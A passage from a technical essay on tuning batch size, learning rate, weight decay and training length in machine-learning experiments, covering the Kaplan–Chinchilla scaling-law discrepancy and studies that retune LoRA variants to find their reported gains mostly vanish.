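In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole account of the critical batch size fails under a now common schedule that raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training and then lowers it. They found that during the constant phase, small batches needed less data to reach a moderate loss but more data to reach a low one. They propose replacing the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which a model never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data.

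However, they used one learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁴, for every batch size from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, and they list this as a limitation. By their derivation, the loss keeps falling only while the batch size exceeds half the learning rate times the noise scale, so halving the learning rate would halve the minimum batch size. The small batches may have stalled because the learning rate was too high for them. If so, the crossing curves are weak evidence about critical batch size as usually defined, with the learning rate retuned for each batch size.

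### Very small batches

Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million active parameters at batch sizes down to one, tuning the learning rate and both of Adam's averaging settings at each size. Training was stable, contrary to many practitioners' belief that small batches make language model training unstable. All four optimizers they tested did best at the smallest batch size. A badly chosen learning rate also did less harm at that size, where Adam came close to its best loss over the whole range of rates they tried.

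The setting that needed the most care was β₂, which controls how quickly old squared gradients decay in Adam's running average. Researchers usually leave it fixed, but with tiny batches the old gradients then decay over far fewer tokens. Marek and colleagues keep the decay constant in tokens by raising the old β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 1, for example, changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. An earlier study that tuned only the learning rate had found that batch sizes of 16 and 32 did worse than 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated it with β₂ rescaled, the difference disappeared.

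Their comparison between optimizers is less settled. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, plain gradient descent with a batch size of one matched AdamW at a batch size of 512, but AdamW ran at published default settings because tuning it would have taken too much compute. On a 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned every optimizer's learning rate, plain gradient descent did slightly worse. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam stayed ahead even at a batch size of one on a model trained on genome data.

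### When memory dictates the batch size

Below the critical batch size, choosing a batch size to fit in memory does little harm to a comparison if the learning rate is tuned for each method, because both methods then perform close to their best. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* swept the learning rate at each batch size and found that the best loss differed by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million.

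A learning rate tuned at one batch size may not suit another. Lee and colleagues report results for ordinary LoRA and PiSSA on the one-billion-parameter model at three batch sizes, averaged over three runs. A researcher might tune LoRA at a batch size of 16, find that 2 × 10⁻⁴ works best, and then keep that rate on a machine with enough memory for larger batches.

| Batch size | LoRA minus PiSSA, both at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | LoRA minus PiSSA, each at its best rate |
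|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.91 | −0.61 |
| 64 | −3.14 | −0.22 |
| 128 | −3.69 | −0.33 |

When the learning rate is carried over, LoRA wins on the small machine and loses heavily on the large one. At a batch size of 128, LoRA falls 4.40 points short and PiSSA 1.04, because LoRA's best rate has risen to 1.1 × 10⁻³ while PiSSA's is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. After tuning, the gaps between methods are all below one point, about as large as the variation between runs.

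Retuning the learning rate does not always make a comparison reliable, though. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, swept the learning rate at every batch size while fine-tuning a larger model for one pass over 100,000 examples. PiSSA still beat MiLoRA, another LoRA variant, at large batch sizes and lost to it at small ones. Each method's original paper had used batch sizes from the range that suited it. Ordinary LoRA at its best batch size beat both, and batch size alone could change accuracy by more than ten points. With so little data, large batches leave few training steps, 781 at a batch size of 128 compared with 6,250 at 16.

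Dang and colleagues found a similar reversal in pretraining, after retuning five optimizers at each batch size. SOAP, which adapts its steps using whole weight matrices, led at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million, behind the related optimizer Shampoo. Differences in batch size also help explain why two optimizer benchmarks disagree. Even with careful tuning, a result obtained at one batch size may not hold at another.

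### Choosing the two in practice

For the batch size, Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest one that gets full speed out of the hardware, measured in tokens per second. On a single device this can be as little as a few thousand tokens. They advise against gradient accumulation, which imitates a larger batch by adding up gradients from several small ones before each step, unless training runs on several devices with a copy of the model on each. A simple way to check for too large a batch is to halve it, retune the rate and train on the same amount of data. If the loss clearly improves, the original batch was too large. Lee and Lee found that the best batch size for LoRA depends strongly on the amount of data but little on the size of the model, so a smaller model can serve for this test if it trains on the full dataset. (Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones is harder.)

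Candidate learning rates should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the ratio between rates matters. Ten linearly spaced values from 0.001 to 0.01 would cover one factor of ten in detail and miss every rate below 0.001. A first pass might use 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², followed by a finer search around the best of these. Lee and colleagues used four values per factor of ten. With that spacing, some candidate always lies within a factor of 1.33 of the best rate, as long as the range includes it.

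The experimenter should widen the range whenever the best value lies at its edge, and stop only when the scores get worse on both sides. If Lee and colleagues had stopped at a learning rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ with a batch size of 128, both LoRA and PiSSA would have scored highest at that last value, and PiSSA would have led by 2.07 points. Beyond that value, PiSSA gets worse and LoRA improves, which shrinks the lead to 0.33 points. The shorter range would therefore have favoured PiSSA even though both methods used it.

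Scores also vary more between runs when the learning rate is near the upper limit. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ and a batch size of 128, another LoRA variant, DoRA, averaged 12.9% with a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs, so a single lucky run could make a poor configuration look good. When two neighbouring rates score about the same, the lower one is usually safer.

Every method in the comparison needs a new learning rate sweep whenever the batch size changes. If the batch size goes from 64 to 256, the square-root rule suggests doubling the rate and the linear rule suggests quadrupling it, while some of the measurements above suggest hardly changing it. A sensible sweep therefore runs from the old rate to four times that rate, with at least one value beyond each end, and uses runs of the intended length. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, the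 best rate at a batch size of 32 fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens, so a sweep with shorter runs would have led to a rate three times too high.

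## Setting weight decay and the length of training

A learning rate sweep finds the best rate for one weight decay and one training length, and changing either can move the best rate. Even so, *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that weight decay usually stays at 0.1 in language model pretraining. The compute budget often determines the training length. Either choice can change which method looks better. In one famous case, developers built language models that were too large for their training data, partly because of results from an unsearched schedule and batch size.

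### Decoupled weight decay and the L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the loss for every weight $w$, which adds $\lambda w$ to that weight's gradient $g$. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the step becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta(g + \lambda w) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

The factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ shrinks the weight, so the penalty and weight decay are the same thing. In Adam they differ, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, and if the gradient contains a penalty term, Adam divides that too. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the shrinking out of the gradient:

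$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. An L2 penalty adds 0.001 to both gradients, but Adam divides the first by about 1 and the second by about 0.01, so the penalty shrinks the second weight about a hundred times faster. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at every step.

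On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Loshchilov and Hutter found that Adam did about as well without an L2 penalty as with the best one, while AdamW reduced the test error by 15% in relative terms. Deep learning libraries commonly offered only the penalty and often labelled it "weight decay". Anyone who compared Adam with plain gradient descent at the same "weight decay" was therefore using a setting that helped gradient descent but did almost nothing for Adam. Loshchilov and Hutter think this helps explain why Adam had a reputation for doing worse on new data.

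AdamW implementations differ in whether they multiply $\lambda$ by the learning rate. The original does not, but PyTorch does, as in the formula above. A PyTorch weight decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001 therefore corresponds to 0.0001 in the original form. Copying 0.1 into the original form would remove a tenth of every weight at each step.

### Why the product matters

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) treats AdamW's weights as a running average of past updates. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies the existing weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so an update made $k$ steps ago has shrunk to $(1-\eta\lambda)^k \approx e^{-k\eta\lambda}$ of its original size. The average therefore covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

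With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the memory is 10,000 steps. After a run of 2,000 steps at a constant rate, 82% of each starting weight is still there, so the decay has barely acted. After 50,000 steps less than 1% is left, and the final weights consist mostly of updates from the last 10,000 or 20,000 steps. (A cosine schedule that falls to zero halves the average rate, so the decay acts half as much in total.)

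Wang and Aitchison prove that the product of the learning rate and the weight decay is what matters in an idealised network, one whose outputs stay the same when every weight is scaled by the same factor. Halving the learning rate, doubling the weight decay, halving the starting weights and doubling Adam's ε does not change such a network's outputs at any step of training. The size of the starting weights matters less as training goes on, which leaves the product as the main setting. Real networks only partly behave this way. Wang and Aitchison cite experiments on small language models in which the final loss depended much less on the learning rate when the product was held fixed than when the weight decay was. But the learning rate on its own still determines whether training is stable, and Bergsma and colleagues point out that the averaging picture leaves out how each update depends on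 the weights before it.

This complicates the learning rate sweep, because at a weight decay of 0.1, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 also cuts the memory from 100,000 steps to 1,000, and nobody can tell from the sweep which change helped. The same weight decay can also affect two methods differently. If method A runs best at a learning rate of 0.001 and method B at 0.0001, then after 20,000 steps at a decay of 0.1, A keeps 14% of its starting weights and B keeps 82%. A better search varies the learning rate and the product of learning rate and weight decay, as *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) does for the smallest of three model sizes.

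### How the best value moves with data and model size

Wang and Aitchison found that the best memory, measured in epochs, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, a dataset four times as large therefore needs a quarter of the weight decay. They tested this on two image classifiers, with 80,000 to 1.28 million images, and on a 124-million-parameter language model. A popular scaling rule lowers the learning rate in proportion as networks get wider, so the weight decay has to rise by the same factor to preserve the memory. When they kept the weight decay fixed, the best learning rate for one width no longer suited another.

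Language models usually see each piece of text only once, so Bergsma and colleagues express the memory as a fraction of the whole run:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $D$ the amount of training data, both in tokens. Across hundreds of models, the best $\tau$ was not constant. It fell roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. Four times the data for the same model therefore halves the best fraction and halves the best product, where a constant fraction would have meant quartering it. Loshchilov and Hutter had proposed a similar square-root rule in 2017, on the basis of only a few experiments.

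At 20 tokens per parameter, the best memory according to the fit is about a fifth of the run. A learning rate of 0.001 with a decay of 0.1 therefore suits a run of 50,000 steps quite well, even though the decay dominates the run. At the same learning rate, a 2,000-step run would need a decay of about 2.4, which few people would think to try.

The best weight decay also rises in proportion to the batch size, until the batch nears its critical size. For a model with 610 million parameters, Bergsma and colleagues compared the usual 0.1 with a tuned value:

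| Batch size (sequences) | Loss with decay 0.1 | Learning rate tuned, decay 0.1 | Decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

The default happens to be right at 252 sequences, but at 8,064 it is 0.032 worse than the best setting, and tuning the learning rate there does not help. This gap is small, but differences between well-tuned methods are often small too.

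Like the scaling rules for batch size, these formulas do not replace a search. Xin tuned the product for language models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, mainly to find out how much of a new Muon decay schedule's advantage survives tuning. With ordinary constant decay, the best product was 0.19 times the value that an existing scaling law gave for the smallest model and 0.33 times for the largest. A trend fitted to the two smaller sizes overshot the largest by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. (The two larger sizes had one seed per setting, and some of the fitted optima lay outside the range Xin had tried.)

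The best value depends on the optimizer too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) report a best weight decay of about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. The best value may also change during training. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) proposes making the decay coefficient follow the learning rate schedule and reports that this produces better models.

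### Epochs and updates

With 50,000 examples and a limit of 10 epochs, a batch size of 50 gives 10,000 updates and a batch size of 500 gives 1,000. Both runs process 500,000 examples and need about the same computation, but the amount of training differs. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001 a weight can move by about 10 in total in the first run and only about 1 in the second. Weight decay also has less effect in the second run. At a decay of 0.1, it removes about 10% of each starting weight, compared with 63% in the first run.

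A shared limit on updates creates the opposite imbalance. If both runs get 10,000 updates, the one with a batch ten times larger goes through the data 100 times instead of 10 and uses ten times the computation. Which quantity to equalise depends on the claim. The number of examples matters when data is scarce, and hours matter when hardware is rented, but the number of updates rarely matters in itself. A paper that gives the number of epochs should also give the batch size and dataset size, so that readers can work out the number of updates.

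### Schedules that decay to the end

Most training runs change the learning rate as they go. A typical schedule starts with a warmup, which raises the rate from near zero over the first steps, and then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

$T$ is the planned length of the decay, so someone has to choose it before training starts, and it affects the learning rate at every step. At step 10,000, the rate has reached zero in a run planned for 10,000 steps but is still at half its peak in a run planned for 20,000. At that higher rate, gradient noise keeps moving the weights around, so the loss is higher than in the run that has finished its decay.

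In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested cosine learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the training run. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A checkpoint taken halfway through a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a run of half the length. Using such checkpoints for comparisons is also risky, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip while the learning rate decays.

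Testing several training lengths with a cosine schedule takes a separate run for each. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown matches the cosine schedule. An experimenter can then train once at the constant rate, save checkpoints and run a separate cooldown from each.

### Early stopping and fixed limits

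With early stopping, the experimenter measures the validation loss at intervals, stops training when it has not improved for some number of checks (the patience), and keeps the weights from the best check. This is in effect a search over training lengths within a single run, and each method gets its own length. It also biases the validation score slightly, because the validation data is used for one more choice.

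Training every method for the same fixed number of epochs can favour one that improves faster early on. Suppose method A's error after $t$ epochs is $20 + 30e^{-t/2}$ percent and method B's is $15 + 40e^{-t/8}$. After 10 epochs A leads, with an error of 20.2% against 26.5%, but B's error is still 11.5 points above the level it is approaching. After 30 epochs B leads by about four points. Loshchilov and Hutter saw a milder version in runs of 1,800 epochs, where the learning curves of Adam and AdamW often coincided for the first half of training and separated only later. A limit that is too long can instead penalise a fast method if it has begun to overfit by the end and the experimenter scores only the final weights.

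Early stopping can end a run too soon when the learning rate decays until the end of training. The validation loss may level off while the rate is high and fall again once the rate drops, so a rule with short patience stops the run before the second fall. Patience is also another hyperparameter, and a value that suits a fast method may cut off a slow one. When the schedule has a planned end, it is usually safer to let each run finish and to treat the length as a hyperparameter with two or three values. If doubling the length, with the schedule stretched to match, changes which method performs best, the original result holds only for the shorter length.

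### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, so for a fixed $C$, a larger model must be trained on less data. The best model size grows as $C^a$, and the best amount of data grows as $C^{1-a}$.

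Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put $a$ at 0.73. At that value, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated $a$ by three methods. They got values of 0.46 to 0.50, which means that model and data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from the optimizer, since Gopher used Adam and Chinchilla used AdamW, which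 Hoffmann and colleagues found to be better.

Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all their models with the same settings: 250,000 steps, about 524,000 tokens per batch, 3,000 steps of warmup and a cosine decay to zero. They tried other schedules and found that the results at convergence hardly depended on them. But they recommended stopping well short of convergence, and their test provides little evidence about how much the schedule matters there.

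Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule used by Kaplan and colleagues, who had read off losses partway through runs planned for about 130 billion tokens, when the learning rate had hardly fallen. Those losses were higher than a shorter run with a completed schedule would have reached, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a decay that doesn't match the length of training raises the loss, but not that it changes the scaling exponent.

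Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then added corrections one at a time on two datasets. Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
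|---|---|---|
| Kaplan settings reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's computation counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. They had noticed that their fixed batch size was inefficient and used a formula to correct for it. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 by tuning the batch size, learning rate and β₂ while leaving the other problems in place, so the formula did its job.)

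The first correction is to count the computation in the final layer, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. This layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. It makes up about 10% of the largest model but over 90% of the smallest, so leaving it out made small models appear to need far less computation than they did.

The other two factors are unsearched hyperparameters. A warmup of 3,000 steps used 1.57 billion tokens, about as many as the smallest models should have seen in total, or more, so they had to train for longer than was efficient just to finish it. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. The fixed batch size left the small models with only a few hundred updates at their best training length. After tuning, the batch size rose from 20 sequences for the smallest model to 640 for the largest,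 while the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024.

Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the exponent in the last row is about 0.5 with no decay. This is strong evidence against the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues gave, at least as most readers understood it. Porian and colleagues accept that "learning rate schedule" could include the warmup, which would make Hoffmann and colleagues partly right, but the experiment Hoffmann and colleagues used to support their explanation varied only the decay. Decay did lower the loss substantially at every scale.

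The shared settings caused a much larger shortfall for small models than for large ones. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets and hardly at all at the largest. Kaplan and colleagues were comparing model sizes, so these unequal shortfalls made larger models look better than they were.

Porian and colleagues worked at about the scale of the Kaplan experiments, well below that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They also tuned only at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which could have favoured that answer. They think this unlikely, because the original settings had favoured small models trained on more tokens, and those would gain little from further tuning. In 2024, Pearce and Song independently studied much smaller models. They also identified the last layer, and found that the learning rate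 had to be tuned but not decayed, but they did not find the warmup problem. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but notes that other groups have replicated the roughly equal growth of model and data.

The search that closed the gap took a modest amount of compute, about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 1.5 × 10²⁰ for one scaling experiment at a constant learning rate. Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar settings using only models of up to 57 million parameters, with less than a tenth of the compute of one such experiment.

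## Ten fine-tuning methods at one learning rate and at their best

In the Kaplan experiments, one set of training settings suited large models better than small ones. A shared learning rate can likewise suit one training method better than another. Some of the most detailed measurements of this effect involve the fine-tuning technique LoRA. Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers and found that 46 did not tune LoRA's learning rate. They also retrained LoRA and nine of its variants to measure how much of the variants' reported advantage remains after tuning.

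A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which it trains:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 128 adjusts about 1 million. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the pretrained model.

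Five of the nine variants change these starting values. PiSSA fills $A$ and $B$ with the strongest components of $W$ and subtracts them from the frozen part, so the model's outputs start out unchanged. MiLoRA does the same with the weakest components, Init[AB] starts both matrices at random values, and LoRA-GA and OLoRA use other decompositions. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the layer's formula, and LoFT changes the optimizer. The papers that introduced these methods reported large gains on Llama models, including around 10% for PiSSA on GSM8K, 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions, and a further 40% over DoRA for LoFT.

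### The gaps after tuning

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and code. They tuned the learning rate for every combination of model and task, and the batch size and rank for some. On the mathematics task with Gemma-3-1B, they tried twelve learning rates from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.3 × 10⁻³ at three batch sizes. They ran each of five methods three times at every setting, so that one table took 540 training runs.

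| Model | Task | Methods | Runs per point | Best method minus worst, each at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 10 | 3 | 0.84 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | Mathematics | 5 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | Code | 5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | 5 | 1 | 1.81 |

All ten methods also peaked at about 37% when used to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B to answer commonsense questions. The methods' scores stayed close when Lee and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 5,000 to 395,000, or trained for two or three epochs instead of one.

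The remaining settings were the same for every method and mostly followed PiSSA's recipe. The original DoRA and MiLoRA papers used a different learning rate schedule, a different warmup and some dropout, so these two methods might do a little better with their own recipes.

### PiSSA against LoRA, rate by rate

The Gemma-3-1B results at a batch size of 64 and a rank of 128 show how much the comparison between the methods depends on the learning rate. Scores are percentages of mathematics problems solved.

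| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54 | **20.68** | +3.14 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | **20.46** | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 13.33 | 9.57 | −3.76 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.48 | 5.78 | +4.30 |

A researcher could report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half if they fixed the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵, or that it seriously harms accuracy if they fixed it at 1.1 × 10⁻³. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points.

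The shortfall identity explains the difference. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, PiSSA is at its peak and LoRA is 2.92 points below its own. PiSSA's observed lead is therefore 0.22 + 2.92 − 0 = 3.14 points, nearly all of it LoRA's shortfall. At 1.1 × 10⁻³, LoRA is only 0.63 points below its peak and PiSSA is 5.15 below, so the lead is 0.22 + 0.63 − 5.15 = −4.30 points. Only the first term, 0.22, compares the methods at their best, and it is smaller than every shortfall except PiSSA's zero.

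PiSSA's lead is also too small to distinguish from chance. The three runs averaged for each peak had a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points, so the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.64. A 95% interval for PiSSA's true lead runs from roughly −1.5 to +2 points. The two methods are therefore close at this setting, but three runs of each are too few to establish that they are equal.

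Lee and colleagues describe no validation set, and their peak scores appear to be the highest averages on the test data. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate a method's performance. If PiSSA's two best learning rates were equally good, taking the higher average would inflate its peak by about 0.2 points, as much as the whole tuned gap. LoRA's peak is inflated by a similar amount, since both methods had the same grid and number of runs, so much of the bias cancels in the comparison. The bias is also far too small to produce the four-point swings between rows.

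### Why the best rates differ

Lee and colleagues attribute the different best rates to curvature. The stability limit on the learning rate falls as the largest curvature rises, so a method that starts in a more sharply curved place should need a lower rate. They estimated the largest curvature with respect to $A$ and $B$ before training, separately for each layer, using 500 training examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, they compared the results with the best learning rates:

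| Method | Typical curvature relative to LoRA | Best learning rate relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | about 18 times lower |

A single-weight example shows why the starting values matter. Let the layer's weight be $w + ba$, and let the loss have curvature $h$ with respect to that weight. Near a minimum, the largest curvature with respect to $a$ and $b$ is $h(a^2 + b^2)$. A LoRA-like start with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ gives $0.01h$, while a start with $a = b = 0.3$ gives $0.18h$, 18 times as high.

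The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across models, but its size varies. PiSSA's curvature on Gemma-3-1B is also well above LoRA's, yet its best rate is only 1.8 to 3.2 times lower, depending on the batch size. The classical limit applies to plain gradient descent, but these experiments used AdamW, which rescales each gradient. In the single-weight case, Adam moves $a$ and $b$ by about the learning rate $\eta$ each, so the layer's weight moves by about $\eta(a + b)$. That is six times further from the second start than from the first, rather than 18 times. This may be why a hundredfold rise in curvature comes with a much smaller drop in the best rate for LoRA-GA, but it doesn't explain PiSSA's tenfold drop on Qwen.

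The curvature explanation fits PiSSA's behaviour at high learning rates worst. PiSSA's higher curvature should make it diverge first, but on Llama-2-7B at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ it still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on code, while LoRA fell to 0% and 13%. Curvature at the start of training is evidently a poor predictor of where training will break down later. It also cannot explain differences between LoRA and variants that may share its starting point, such as DoRA and LoFT. Lee and colleagues left those differences for future work.

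The measurement is still useful for deciding where to search, and it takes about ten minutes per layer on one graphics card. Whether a variant needs a higher or lower learning rate than LoRA mostly stayed the same across models and tasks, so someone who has already tuned LoRA can start a search for PiSSA at lower rates.

### An independent study with twenty variants

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found much the same result with more methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and 20 variants at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and tested the models' mathematics on GSM8K. At 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and LoRA 52.82%, a lead of 11 points. With each method at its best rate, the top variant was LoRA+, which gives LoRA's two matrices different learning rates. It scored 75.59%, and LoRA scored 75.51%. On code, only two variants beat LoRA, both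 marginally. Results on language understanding and image classification were similar.

He and colleagues used one seed per setting, so their ranking of the leading methods means little. The agreement between the two groups is better evidence, because they used different code, a different rank (8 instead of 128 in most of the comparisons above) and mostly different variants. Lee and Lee's batch size experiments also suggest that the reported advantages of PiSSA and MiLoRA could come from the choice of batch size.

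He et al. offer another explanation for why some variants beat LoRA when the learning rate isn't tuned. Because $B$ starts at zero, LoRA's first gradients are small, and at a low learning rate it learns too little before training ends. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger. This explanation is compatible with the curvature account, because in the single-weight case larger starting values of $a$ and $b$ raise both the gradients and the curvature. Under both explanations, a low shared learning rate holds LoRA back more than the variants designed to start faster.

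### Advantages that may be real

Some variants may have an advantage that tuning does not remove. The best candidate is LoRA-One, a successor to LoRA-GA. It also takes its starting matrices from the gradient on the new task, but uses only the strongest directions and scales them differently. Lee and colleagues list it among the exceptions to their findings, and say its developers reported a lead of about 2% over LoRA on Llama after a thorough learning rate sweep. It is also one of only two methods in their audit whose papers tuned both LoRA's learning rate and its batch size. Neither retraining study reports a test of LoRA-One, so the only evidence for the lead is the developers' own sweep. That lead is about as large as the widest gap in the retraining experiments, where some of the spread was probably noise.

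Other advantages appear only at certain ranks. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA's best mathematics score was up to 1.67 points below LoRA's at ranks of 32 and under, but 0.22 and 0.33 points above it at ranks of 128 and 256. With five methods, seven ranks and two tasks, a few gaps of about a point would turn up by chance. PiSSA's weakness at low ranks probably isn't due to chance, because it recurs on Llama-2-7B. There, PiSSA trailed LoRA by 1.0 point on mathematics and 2.1 on code at rank 8, and by no more than 0.2 on either at rank 128.

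DoRA's advantage at low ranks looks less certain. At rank 8 on Gemma-3-1B, it beat LoRA by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code. At the same rank on Llama-2-7B, it beat LoRA by 0.7 points on mathematics but trailed by 2.3 on code, though the Llama-2-7B results are from single runs.

The best learning rate also depends on the rank. For LoRA, it was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. A study that varies the rank at one fixed learning rate will therefore favour some ranks over others. Lee and colleagues suspect this partly explains why several earlier papers found no steady gain from higher ranks.

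A variant may also be worth using if it tolerates poor settings, even if its peak accuracy is no higher, because many users can run only a few trials. The Gemma-3-1B results are some evidence that PiSSA tolerates poor settings better than LoRA does. At a batch size of 64, PiSSA came within about 10% of the highest accuracy at four of the twelve learning rates, and LoRA did so at three. PiSSA also had one more such rate than LoRA at each of the other two batch sizes. Someone who picked one of the twelve rates at random would get an average accuracy of 14.1% with PiSSA and 12.3% with LoRA.

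This advantage is real but modest, and it depends on which learning rates are in the grid. PiSSA leads at low rates mostly because its best learning rate is lower, which helps only users whose default is low. Adding more low rates to the grid would increase its average lead without making it more tolerant of different learning rates. The width of the usable range is a better measure of that tolerance.

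A method that tolerates changes in one setting may also be sensitive to another. When He and colleagues raised the batch size to 256, LoRA fell from 72.71% to 65.28% on GSM8K, while LoRA-GA largely kept its accuracy. Adding dropout cut LoRA-GA from 72.02% to 51.33% but hardly affected most other methods. They changed one setting at a time and kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which was already below LoRA's best. A higher rate might have recovered some of the accuracy LoRA lost at the large batch size.

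Some variants are designed to preserve more of what the model already knew, so accuracy isn't the only reason to choose one. Others need more resources to run. In the setup that He and colleagues measured, DoRA used 75% more memory than LoRA.

### The same pattern in language models from 2017

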